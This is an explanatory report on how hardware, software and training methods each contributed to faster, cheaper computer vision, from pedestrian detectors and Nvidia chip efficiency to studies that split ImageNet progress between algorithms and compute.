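Graphics cards make it harder to divide the credit between hardware and software. *Pedestrian detection at 100 frames per second*, published in 2012 by Benenson, Mathias and colleagues, reports the speed of their program after each change. Their own version of the 2009 method, without a cascade, processed 0.08 frames a second on an Intel Core i7 processor and 1.38 on the graphics card. They then trained five detectors for different pedestrian sizes and adjusted them to the sizes in between, so that the program never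 had to resize the picture. This raised the speed to 2.68 frames a second, and adding a cascade raised it to 50. On a logarithmic scale, the graphics card accounted for 44% of the gain from 0.08 to 50, and the later changes for 56%.

This split depends on starting from a very slow program. The graphics card made the exhaustive search 17 times faster, but it sped up the 2010 detector much less. That detector ran at 2.7 to 6.5 frames a second on an ordinary processor, depending on how small the pedestrians were, and at about 10 on the card, because it has to alternate between measuring edges and scoring windows, which slows a graphics card down. The gain from a cascade also depended on the program, at about five times for the older methods and about 20 times for the new one. Avoiding the resizing doubled the speed without the cascade and made detection about five times faster with it, so its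 share of the credit depends on the order in which the changes are counted.

Benenson and colleagues reached 135 frames a second by adding a second camera. From the two views, the program works out where the ground is and how far away upright objects are, so it can skip places where no pedestrian could be standing. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, but the extra camera makes the system more expensive. With one camera, the program ran at 20 frames a second on a high-end laptop, which also had an Nvidia graphics chip.

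## Is the growth in chip speed since the 2000s still Moore's law?

By 2012 vision researchers were turning to graphics cards for more speed, because ordinary processors no longer sped up old programs as they had in the 1990s. Moore's law in its strict sense still held, but the separate trend that had made smaller transistors faster without making chips hotter had broken down. Most gains in speed since then have come from circuits designed for particular kinds of arithmetic.

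### The end of Dennard scaling

The second trend takes its name from Robert Dennard, an IBM scientist who co-wrote a paper about it in 1974, according to Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on the blog of the chip maker Nvidia. A switching transistor uses power roughly in proportion to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed,

where capacitance measures how much electric charge each switch has to move. If every side of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its old length, twice as many fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Each one then uses half as much power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5), so the whole chip gets no hotter. With twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, it can do 2.8 times as much work.

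In the mid-2000s, voltages stopped falling in proportion to transistor size, because a transistor with a very low voltage leaks current even when it is off. At a fixed voltage, a smaller transistor that runs 1.4 times as fast uses as much power as the old one, so twice as many of them give off twice the heat. Chip makers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds. Within the same power limit, a chip can do only about 1.4 times as much work after each shrink. Five shrinks then give less than a sixfold gain, compared with about 180-fold under Dennard scaling.

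This probably helps explain why Koch and colleagues found that a solver from 2000 ran only 20 times faster on a modern computer. It also made energy the main limit on speed, because a chip with a fixed power supply gets faster only if each operation takes less energy. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, drew that conclusion in the abstract of a talk for the University of British Columbia's department of electrical and computer engineering.

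### The same sum at every pixel

Ordinary processors use very little of their energy for arithmetic. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally gives the example of a processor that uses 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an instruction to add two 16-bit numbers. The addition itself needs 0.032 picojoules, about 1/8,000 of that. The processor uses the rest for work such as fetching the instruction, guessing which one comes next and moving the numbers around.

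That overhead is justified in programs full of decisions, such as an optimisation solver, but much of the work on a picture involves none. For example, a program can find edges by multiplying each pixel and its eight neighbours by nine fixed numbers, the same at every position, and adding up the results. This takes about 5.5 million operations for a frame of 640 by 480 pixels. No position depends on the result at another, so a thousand arithmetic units can divide the work and follow the same instructions.

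GPUs already ran one short program for every pixel on the screen to draw three-dimensional scenes. Many neural networks for vision also repeat one operation, a sliding sum, with different sets of numbers. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2012 system that needed 16,000 processor cores to classify images and a 2013 system that did the same task with 2 cores and 4 GPUs.

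Chip makers then designed hardware specifically for neural networks. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, from 2015, uses a grid of multiply-and-add circuits that pass numbers to their neighbours. Nvidia added tensor cores to its GPUs in 2017. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014, whose design imitates nerve cells, detected and classified objects in video at 30 frames a second using 63 milliwatts of power, less than a small LED bulb uses.

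Moravec's old objection to specialised machines still applies, because they must be replaced when the task changes. Chips take two to three years to develop, as Tselepi and colleagues note, and designing one is worthwhile only if it will be used for more than three years. Nvidia's compromise is to put specialised instructions in a programmable chip. Dally said in a talk reported in NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) that such instructions should be "complex enough to amortise overhead" but still suit almost any application.

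### Dividing up a thousandfold gain

Dally has also estimated where the speed of Nvidia's chips came from. The K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion neural-network operations a second, and the H100, about ten years later, could do 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added the B200, which can do 20,000 trillion. The shares below are on the same logarithmic scale as those for other fields.

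| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Share of the gain | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 |
| Instructions that do more at once | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 10% | 2 |
| Two chips sold as one | – | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 |

Dally rounds the last total to 5,000.

The second row is about overhead. Even on a GPU, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its numbers costs about 30 picojoules on the manufacturing process that Dally uses for comparison. Early GPUs paid this for every multiply-and-add. Newer instructions do much more arithmetic for the same 30 picojoules:

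| Instruction | Operations | Energy for the arithmetic | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and one addition | 2 | 1.5 picojoules | 15.8 picojoules |
| Four of each | 8 | 6 picojoules | 4.5 picojoules |
| Multiply two 4 by 4 matrices and add the result to a third | 128 | 110 picojoules | 1.1 picojoules |

The last instruction cuts the energy per operation about 14-fold, close to the 12.5 that Dally credits to instructions.

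The manufacturing process contributed least, apart from the factors of two. In a 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* at the National University of Singapore, Dally said that the spacing of the chip's wires had shrunk a little less than threefold. The names of the processes went from 28 nanometres to 4, a sevenfold change, but he called these numbers "a little bit made up". Moore's law would have given a 32-fold gain over ten years. If the process contributed a factor of 2.5, smaller transistors supplied little more than one of the ten doublings between the K20X and the H100.

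That conclusion depends on Dally measuring the gain from manufacturing as the improvement in performance per watt. But smaller transistors also let designers fit more of them on a chip. The H100's designers could not have fitted all its matrix circuits on a chip made in 2012. Designers came up with the shorter formats and larger instructions, but these needed the room that growing transistor counts provided. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) lists rising transistor counts and specialised design among the main causes of faster AI chips.

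Rahman's measurements avoid the problem by keeping the number format fixed. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 36% a year, or about 22-fold in a decade, and the trend for 32-bit numbers was similar. This is somewhat slower than Moore's law, and part of the growth comes from larger chips that draw more power. Most of the difference between 22-fold and 1,000-fold comes from shorter number formats and tensor cores.

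Dally's figures also come from Nvidia, which sells the chips and benefits from crediting its own engineers rather than the factories that make the chips. Starting the comparison with the K20X also helps Nvidia's case, since by Dally's account the company designed that chip for graphics and scientific computing, not for neural networks.

The gain from skipping zeros is the most doubtful. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so a chip can save work if a network's developers set two of every four parameters to zero. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, writes that "no one uses" this feature but that Nvidia's headline speeds assume it. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 on 16-bit numbers, but the figure without skipping zeros is 989 trillion. Dropping this factor would cut the thousandfold gain to 500-fold and raise manufacturing's share of the gain only from 13%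 to 15%.

The trade publication The Next Platform divides the same total differently, crediting shorter number formats with a factor of 4 and the chip's design with 100. A format with a quarter as many bits takes a quarter as much energy to move, but the energy needed to multiply two numbers falls with the square of their length, which gives Dally's factor of 16 for shorter formats. Manufacturing accounts for 2.5 in both versions, so they differ only in how they label the rest.

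### Eight bits instead of 32

A chip from 2012 typically stored each of a network's numbers in 32 bits, or 32 zeros and ones. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the program has to round each number to a whole number of steps. Suppose the steps are 0.01 for a network's parameters and 0.02 for the values they multiply (invented figures). A parameter of 0.637 becomes 64 steps, and a value of 1.213 becomes 61 steps. The chip multiplies the two integers, and the program converts the answer back:

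64 × 61 = 3,904, and 3,904 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.7808.

The exact answer is 0.7727, so the error is about 1%. A network adds up many such products before converting the total, and some of the rounding errors cancel. An image classifier is correct as long as the right category gets the highest score, so the remaining error usually doesn't change its answer.

In the energy figures that Dally uses, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers and adding the result to a total takes 4.6 picojoules. Multiplying two 8-bit integers and adding the result to a 32-bit integer total, which leaves room for the sum to grow, takes 0.3 picojoules, about a fifteenth as much. With 8-bit numbers, the chip also fetches only a quarter as many bits from memory.

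This saving requires changes to both the chip and the network. A chip without 8-bit circuits has to process the short numbers in its 32-bit ones, so they save memory but hardly any arithmetic. The network's developers also have to choose the steps well. With 8 bits and steps of 0.01, the largest possible parameter is 1.27. A single parameter of 12.7 would force the program to use steps of 0.1, which would round 0.637 to 0.6, an error of 6%.

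Engineers usually clip outliers, replacing them with the largest value that fits. This makes a few numbers quite wrong but all the others more precise. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said the best choice of clipping point makes 4-bit numbers almost as accurate as 6-bit ones. Nvidia's newest format also gives every group of 16 numbers its own step size, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. If accuracy still drops too far, developers can continue training the network with the rounding included, so that its parameters adapt.

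It is therefore unclear whether to credit hardware or software with the 16-fold gain from shorter formats, since most of it requires both an 8-bit network and the new chip. The Shapley value splits this kind of interaction evenly. On a logarithmic scale, an even split would move a fifth of Nvidia's thousandfold gain from hardware to software, and crediting software with the whole 16-fold gain would move two fifths.

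### What a dollar and a watt buy

A battery-powered camera needs speed per watt as well as per dollar. The table gives several estimates of how fast both have grown. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Grace (2017) is a later investigation by the researcher who surveyed six domains.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, for comparison | 41% | 2 years |
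| Speed per dollar, the two decades or so before the slowdown (Grace) | 78% | 1.2 years |
| Speed per dollar, recent years as of 2017 (Grace) | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Speed per dollar, general GPUs (Epoch AI, older estimate) | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Speed per dollar, AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Speed per watt, leading AI chips (Epoch AI, 2024) | 40% | 2 years |

In 2017 Grace tentatively concluded that the time computing took to become ten times cheaper had lengthened from four years to twelve. She called the price data "a real mess", but two separate sources, the theoretical speeds of GPUs and a public collection of benchmark results, both showed a slowdown. The slowdown did not last for AI chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has about 200 times the performance, which makes it 37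 times better value.

The current rate of 49% a year has an error range of 36 to 66%, so it is consistent with Moore's law in the looser sense of price-performance. Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then about doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The sales data behind these figures end in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November 2026, still gives the same overall rate.

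Epoch's measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so an 8-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 32-bit one. Performance per dollar on 8-bit networks may therefore have grown by more than 49% in years when chip makers added shorter formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speed on 32-bit numbers, which leaves out the gain from shorter formats.

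Prices also include profit, so they can rise or fall without any change in the technology. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average of the AI chips sold at the end of 2025, partly because Epoch uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while buyers of Nvidia's chips also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

At Epoch's estimated 2025 price of $26,000, an H100 gives about 38 billion 16-bit FLOPS per dollar, not counting any speedup from skipping zeros. The AlexNet camera that needed a peak of 170 billion FLOPS would use about $4.50 worth of that chip, compared with $170 at the hypothetical price of a billion FLOPS per dollar. An H100 is impractical to put in a camera, but one in a data centre could in principle process video from about 5,800 such cameras.

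These prices are for data-centre chips, which have to be excellent at arithmetic and can be very expensive. The price of a phone or a small board also covers memory and other parts, so a board's price can rise with the price of memory even as its arithmetic gets cheaper. The estimate for general GPUs, a doubling every 2.5 years, is older than the rate for AI chips but is probably a better guide to what a hobbyist or small company can buy.

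Speed per watt has improved at about the same rate as Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt. At that peak efficiency, running AlexNet on 30 frames a second would take 0.03 watts, or about 0.12 watts for code that reaches a quarter of the peak. Improving by 40% a year gives a 57-fold gain over twelve years. Dally reports a 1,250-fold gain over the same length of time, mainly because he also counts the move to shorter number formats and skipping zeros. His chips became 5,000 times faster but only 1,250 times more efficient, so each one now draws about four times as much power.

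Desislavov and colleagues estimated the energy a network uses per picture by dividing the operations it needs by the operations a GPU can do per joule. They found that the energy used by the most accurate networks grew exponentially, even though chips improved. But the energy used by the models that came into general use a year or two after each breakthrough stayed almost constant while accuracy rose. In their data, Nvidia's T4 from 2018 was far more efficient than the trend. It was designed for inference and ran partly on 16-bit numbers.

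### Faster programs on the same chip

Nearly all these figures are peak speeds, and memory is a common reason programs fall short of them. In Dally's figures, fetching a 32-bit number from a chip's main memory takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying two such numbers. Reading from a small memory on the chip takes 5 picojoules. A program that often reads from main memory therefore wastes energy as well as time.

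To avoid this, most vision researchers use libraries of routines that specialists have tuned for a particular chip, rather than tuning their own code. One of the most important is cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks, which grew out of a project that Dally started in late 2010. When Nvidia releases a faster version, programs that use the library can speed up with little or no rewriting. Improvements to compilers, which translate a program into the chip's own instructions, can have the same effect.

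Chip makers submit results in regular rounds to MLPerf, a public benchmark run by a non-profit organisation. They often enter the same hardware again, so the results can show how much software alone speeds up a chip. Nvidia's A100 ran up to 2.5 times faster in a 2022 round than in its first, about two and a half years earlier, with only the software changed. The tests measure training, and several are vision tasks, including image classification and object detection.

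In that round, Nvidia's next chip, the H100, was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 was at first. If the two maximum figures apply to the same task, better software accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the new chip for a factor of 2.7, so software gets 48% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. A buyer who compared the two chips at their launches would have credited the whole gain to hardware.

The H100 improved even faster after its launch. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said that Nvidia had about a week to prepare for the chip's first round of MLPerf inference tests and ran it practically untuned. Six months later, the same hardware was 2.5 to 3 times faster. Part of that improvement came from the poor start, and a chip that has been on sale for years has less left to gain. As with optimisation solvers, companies also tune hardest for published tests, so a small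 firm's own vision network may not benefit as much.

Software is still raising delivered speed in AI more broadly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The extra factor of about 1.8 combines better use of each chip with any other change not measured by peak 8-bit speed, such as faster memory. Agents rely on language models, which spend much of their running time waiting for data from memory, so the figure can't be applied directly to a network that processes camera images.

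## How much of the progress in image recognition came from better methods?

The face and pedestrian detectors of the 2000s looked for patterns that people had designed, such as brightness differences and edge directions. AlexNet learned its own patterns from more than a million photographs, and most later systems also learn theirs. Researchers have since estimated how much of the improvement after 2012 came from better methods and how much from more computing power. They mostly measured training, so their results apply only partly to a camera that has to process 30 frames a second.

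### What AlexNet needed

AlexNet's basic method was more than twenty years old. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a small neural network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. Backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. AlexNet used the same procedure and a similar layered design on a far larger scale. In this table, the figures for the digit reader come from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022), who rebuilt the network for his essay *Deep Neural Nets*, and those for AlexNet come from Hernandez and Brown.

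| | Digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 7,291 | 1.28 million | 176 |
| Passes through the pictures | 23 | 90 | 4 |
| Multiply-and-add pairs per picture | 64,000 | 770 million | 12,000 |

Together, the three ratios mean that AlexNet took about 8 million times as much arithmetic to train as the digit reader, which took three days on a Sun workstation. At the same speed, AlexNet would have taken about 68,000 years.

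GPUs made the larger scale practical. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that moving neural networks to GPUs made them 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two GPUs. Without the 35-fold speedup, training would have taken about six months, and researchers usually have to train a network many times before it works well.

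ImageNet mattered because a large network can memorise a small set of pictures instead of learning what they have in common. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, and even ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs were too few to prevent memorising. AlexNet's designers therefore added slightly altered copies of the photographs and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. They also made the network learn faster by replacing the usual function inside each artificial neuron with the ReLU, a simpler function that changes negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

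The GPUs, the photographs and the techniques were probably all necessary for AlexNet's success, so giving each a percentage of the credit would explain little. Credit for the later improvements is easier to divide.

### Matching AlexNet with less training

Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later networks until each one matched AlexNet, which put the right category among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. The 44-fold fall in training operations between 2012 and 2019 comes from these experiments. The total for each network is the number of passes through ImageNet times the operations per pass, so the gain splits into two factors. The table lists the networks that held the record for training efficiency:

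| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per picture | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

EfficientNet-B0 needed 4 passes through the training data, compared with 90 for AlexNet, and 390 million multiply-and-add pairs per picture, compared with 770 million. On a logarithmic scale, the drop in passes accounts for 82% of the combined reduction in computation.

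That 82% does not raise the frame rate. A camera runs the finished network once per frame, so the network's speed doesn't depend on whether it learned in 4 passes or 90. On the same chip, with equally good code, EfficientNet-B0 could process only about twice as many frames a second as AlexNet. ShuffleNet was harder to train but could process 5.5 times as many as AlexNet. GoogLeNet improved training efficiency but needed 2.6 times as many operations per picture as AlexNet, which made live video harder.

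These figures understate the gain for cameras because training stopped as soon as the networks matched AlexNet. With full training, a much smaller network can do equally well, and Hernandez and Brown report that operations per picture fell 18-fold at one level of accuracy and 10-fold at another.

The number of passes also depends on the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The usual schedule cuts the rate sharply every 30 passes, and many networks matched AlexNet at pass 31, just after the first cut. When Hernandez and Brown made the rate fall smoothly, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, with little change in final accuracy. They left AlexNet on its original schedule.

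Other choices in the comparison put the newer networks at a disadvantage. Only AlexNet had been tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy, and the count of operations leaves out savings from shorter number formats and better GPU code. Newer networks also did not always need fewer operations to reach this level. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more than AlexNet, although it was more accurate when fully trained.

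Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold gain to five improvements:

- Sparsity means leaving out many of the connections in a network. They credit it with at least the 4.3-fold gain that GoogLeNet achieved.
- Batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range during training. In one published test, it cut the training operations needed to match a 2014 network 14-fold.
- Residual connections carry a layer's input past the layer, so that the layer only has to learn a correction. They give no separate figure for this.
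- Better scaling means choosing a network's size to suit the task. Shrinking one network, ResNet-50, to suit AlexNet's level of accuracy made its training 2.1 times as efficient.
- Architecture search uses a program to try out many designs. EfficientNet, which relied on it, was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet.

The four figures multiply to about 230, five times the measured total, so the improvements must overlap. They were not tested one at a time across all the networks, and the paper warns that such gains may combine unpredictably.

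### A formula fitted to 124 networks

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took accuracies from published papers instead of retraining the networks. They collected 124 networks tested on ImageNet, with at most three from each paper, and estimated how much computation it took to train each one. They left out later copies of older networks, whose reported results seemed unreliable. They also excluded networks designed by architecture search, which should rule out EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold figure.

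Their formula treats accuracy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for computing power and one for data:

accuracy = S(C) × S(D), where S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × years since 2012 + 0.063 × ln(pictures ÷ 1.28 million)

The function S turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and levels off as it approaches 1. For AlexNet, the years and logarithms are all zero, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.709 × 0.856 = 61%. Ten times the computation in 2012 would have raised that to 66%. Three more years of better methods, with AlexNet's computation and data, would have raised it to 69%.

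In C, a year of better methods adds 0.159, slightly more than multiplying computation by 2.8 would add. At that rate, the computation needed halves every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data to allow for chance, the average was nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25. At 4 months, methods would be improving about eightfold a year, and at 25 months slightly more slowly than Moore's law. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months falls well inside the interval. The yearly gain in the use of data, 0.019, is too small to distinguish from zero, so better methods seem to have reduced the need for computation more than the need for photographs.

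Shapley averaging over compute, data and year gives these shares of the improvement between pairs of well-known networks:

| From | To | Fall in errors (percentage points) | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 23.7 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 24.0 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 24.2 | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 24.8 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
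| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 10.9 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 6.6 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and ViT-H/14, a transformer, from 2020. The shares hardly change when the researchers use the log-odds of accuracy, ln(accuracy ÷ error), which gives more weight to gains near 100%. Epoch AI, the institute where they worked, summarises the results as roughly 45% of progress from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data.

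Algorithms get much less credit for the later period than for the years up to 2015. Their share falls because developers increased computation and data faster. The formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, so the decline doesn't show that researchers were running out of ideas.

Bigger training budgets account for part of the progress that came from more compute. Training AlexNet took about 11 GPU-days, and training ResNeXt-101 in 2017 took more than 80, according to Thompson and colleagues. By 2020, one leading system trained for 11 days on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores. Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold gain from methods by 2018. When this is combined with the 300,000-fold growth in the largest AI training runs, methods account for 20% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale and better chips for 13%.

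In the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted, the time in which the training computation for a given accuracy halves shrinks slowly at first and then collapses:

| Accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The halving time in the last row drops to 0.7 months because of the shape of the formula. With 2012 methods and AlexNet's photographs, S(D) is 0.856, so no amount of computation could bring accuracy above 86%. Reaching 80% would take about 100,000 times AlexNet's computation, and reaching 85% would take hundreds of billions of times as much as AlexNet used. Near that limit, a tiny yearly improvement in the use of data greatly reduces the computation needed. The 0.7 months therefore reflects the limit set by the data more than an observed monthly halving.

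Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because they chose an easy target. That can explain only a little of the difference, because even at 60% the formula gives 7.7 months, about half the 16 months Hernandez and Brown measured. Erdil and Besiroglu also point to better GPU libraries, whose effect Hernandez and Brown could not detect because they ran old and new networks with the same modern software.

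No decomposition from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced these two for vision. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) names them as two of the few studies of their kind, and more recent work by Gundlach and colleagues covers only language models. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, still takes its rate for vision, about 2.5-fold a year, from Erdil and Besiroglu. Researchers have instead studied how much effort the progress took. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists two 2025 estimates for computer vision, in which each doubling of cumulative research effort yielded roughly 1.2 or 1.3 doublings of efficiency. The ranges around both estimates include values below one.

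### Training old networks in new ways

Retraining an old network with newer methods avoids the biases of fitted formulas. Because the network stays the same size, any gain in accuracy requires no extra computation on the camera.

Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit reader. The original pictures seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a larger collection, to the same 16 by 16 pixels. He trained the network on his laptop's ordinary processor in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original three days on a Sun workstation. Moore's law would have given a factor of about 90,000 over the 33 years between the two runs, but he did not use the laptop's GPU or neural-network circuits. Some of the 3,000-fold speedup comes from better code, because the original ran on a simulator written in the programming language Lisp.

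His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, while the original had misread 102. He then added newer methods one after another:

| Change | Passes through the data | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Newer way of scoring errors in training | 23 | 87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting parameters | 23 | 72 |
| Training pictures shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 32 |

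The newer scoring rule made the network memorise its training digits perfectly but recognise new ones slightly less accurately. Most of the later gain came from methods that prevent memorising, which AlexNet had also used.

The improved network uses the same amount of arithmetic as the old one to read a digit, but it took almost four times as long to train, which would have been nearly 12 days in 1989. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the experiment as a gain without extra computation, which is true for inference but not for training.

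More data also helped. With about seven times as many training digits, the network made 54 errors using the old methods and 24 using the newer ones. Shapley averaging attributes 69% of the improvement from 82 errors to 24 to methods and 31% to data. The two gains overlap, so each removes fewer errors once the other is in place. Shifting existing pictures is an easier way to get some of the benefit of collecting new ones.

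For live video, the 3,000-fold speedup matters most, and none of it came from better training methods. A training step takes about three times as much computation as inference on one picture, so the Sun workstation would have needed about half a second to read a digit, while the laptop needs about a fifth of a millisecond.

Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. A miniature transformer with about the same number of parameters and operations could not match the old design, and residual connections and normalisation become useful only in much larger networks. He concluded that going much further in 1989 would have required a bigger computer. His result probably understates what newer methods can do for today's cheap devices, which run networks far larger than the digit reader. ShuffleNet, a small network by current standards, uses both residual connections and normalisation, and performs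 about 2,000 times as many operations per picture as the digit reader.

Better training also improved ResNet-50, a network of practical size. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) raised its accuracy from 75.3% to 79.3% with better training and small design changes that barely affected the amount of computation. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, reached 80.4% with a more demanding training procedure and no design changes. This removed about a fifth of the original errors without adding any computation per frame.

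*Revisiting ResNets* (2021) raised the accuracy of a more accurate ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2% through better training alone. It also criticises papers that compare a new design trained by modern methods with an old one trained by dated methods, because they credit the design with gains that came from the training. This error doesn't change the total credit due to software, but it may lead developers to switch to a new network when retraining the old one would do nearly as well.

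### The price of fewer errors

The strongest case for computing power comes from Thompson and colleagues, who updated *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in 2022 with data from more papers. For 80 networks tested on ImageNet, they related the error rate to the computation used in training:

computation ∝ (1 ÷ error rate)^12.5

Halving the errors takes more than 5,000 times (2^12.5) as much computation, with a 95% interval of about 1,500 to 17,500 times. Computation alone explains 71% of the variation in the networks' error rates (on a logarithmic scale).

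The exponent is not very stable. In the 2020 version, which used fewer networks, it was 9, so halving errors would take only about 500 times as much computation, and computation explained 43% of the variation. The relationship is also a correlation, which could be affected by the selection bias that Whitfill described. The 2022 formula has no separate term for data, so any gain from extra photographs counts as a gain from computation.

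When Thompson and colleagues added the year to their formula, they found that three years of better methods had the same effect as ten times as much computation. At that rate, the computation needed for a given accuracy halves about every 11 months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated nine months, and Hernandez and Brown estimated 16, so the three studies roughly agree about how fast methods improved. Thompson and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they ask how much computation further accuracy requires, and even a tenfold saving every three years is small beside a factor of 5,000.

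Their coefficient for the year implies that, with computation held fixed, the error rate falls by about 5% a year, so better methods alone would take nearly 14 years to halve it. AlexNet misclassified about 37% of the test photographs, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, and the best system of 2022 misclassified 9%. Ten years of better methods, at 5% a year, would have cut AlexNet's error rate to about 22%. On a logarithmic scale, methods then account for about 36% of the improvement, and more computation and data for the rest. This is close to the shares that Erdil and Besiroglu found for the later networks.

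Statistical theory allows for a much smaller increase in computation. Thompson and colleagues note that prediction error typically falls with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Large neural networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow fourfold too. Training computation grows with the product of the two, which gives a factor of 16. The gap between 16 and 5,000 suggests that better methods could still greatly reduce the computation needed. *GATE* includes a rough theoretical estimate that ViT-H/14 could have been trained with about ten billion times less computation, though the estimate rests on a chain of approximations.

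Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching a 5% error rate would need 567 times more computation, and that training would cost about a billion dollars at 2022 prices. They did not expect anyone to pay that, and argued that further progress would have to come from more efficient methods.

The 12.5-power formula makes the improvements to ResNet-50 look more valuable. The network's published starting score is 75.3% in one paper and 76.5% in another, and the best retrained version scored 80.4%. By the formula, getting the same reduction in errors from computation alone would have taken 10 to 18 times as much of it.

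The number of operations a network needs for each picture, which determines whether it can keep up with a camera, also rises steeply with accuracy. Thompson and colleagues examined EfficientNet, a family of networks that came close to the best available accuracy at most of its sizes. Within that family, operations per picture grow with the 12.3rd power of accuracy, measured as one divided by the error rate. Halving the errors by enlarging the network would take about 5,000 times as many operations per picture. By the same relationship, allowing a tenth more errors, such as 22% instead of 20%, lets a device use a network with about a third of the operations.

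## How did neural networks become fast enough for live video on cheap devices?

After 2013, researchers reduced the computation needed to run a network on each frame in two ways. They stopped object detectors from repeating work on the same picture, and they designed small classification networks that needed far fewer operations for the same accuracy. The new networks were still hard to use on cheap chips, many of which ran them much more slowly than expected from their operation counts.

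### Removing repeated work from object detection

A classifier such as AlexNet gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector has to find every object and draw a box around it. The face detectors of the 1990s tested windows at every position and many sizes, which would be impractical with a large network. Running AlexNet on the 246,766 windows that Rowley's detector checked would take about 350 trillion operations per picture.

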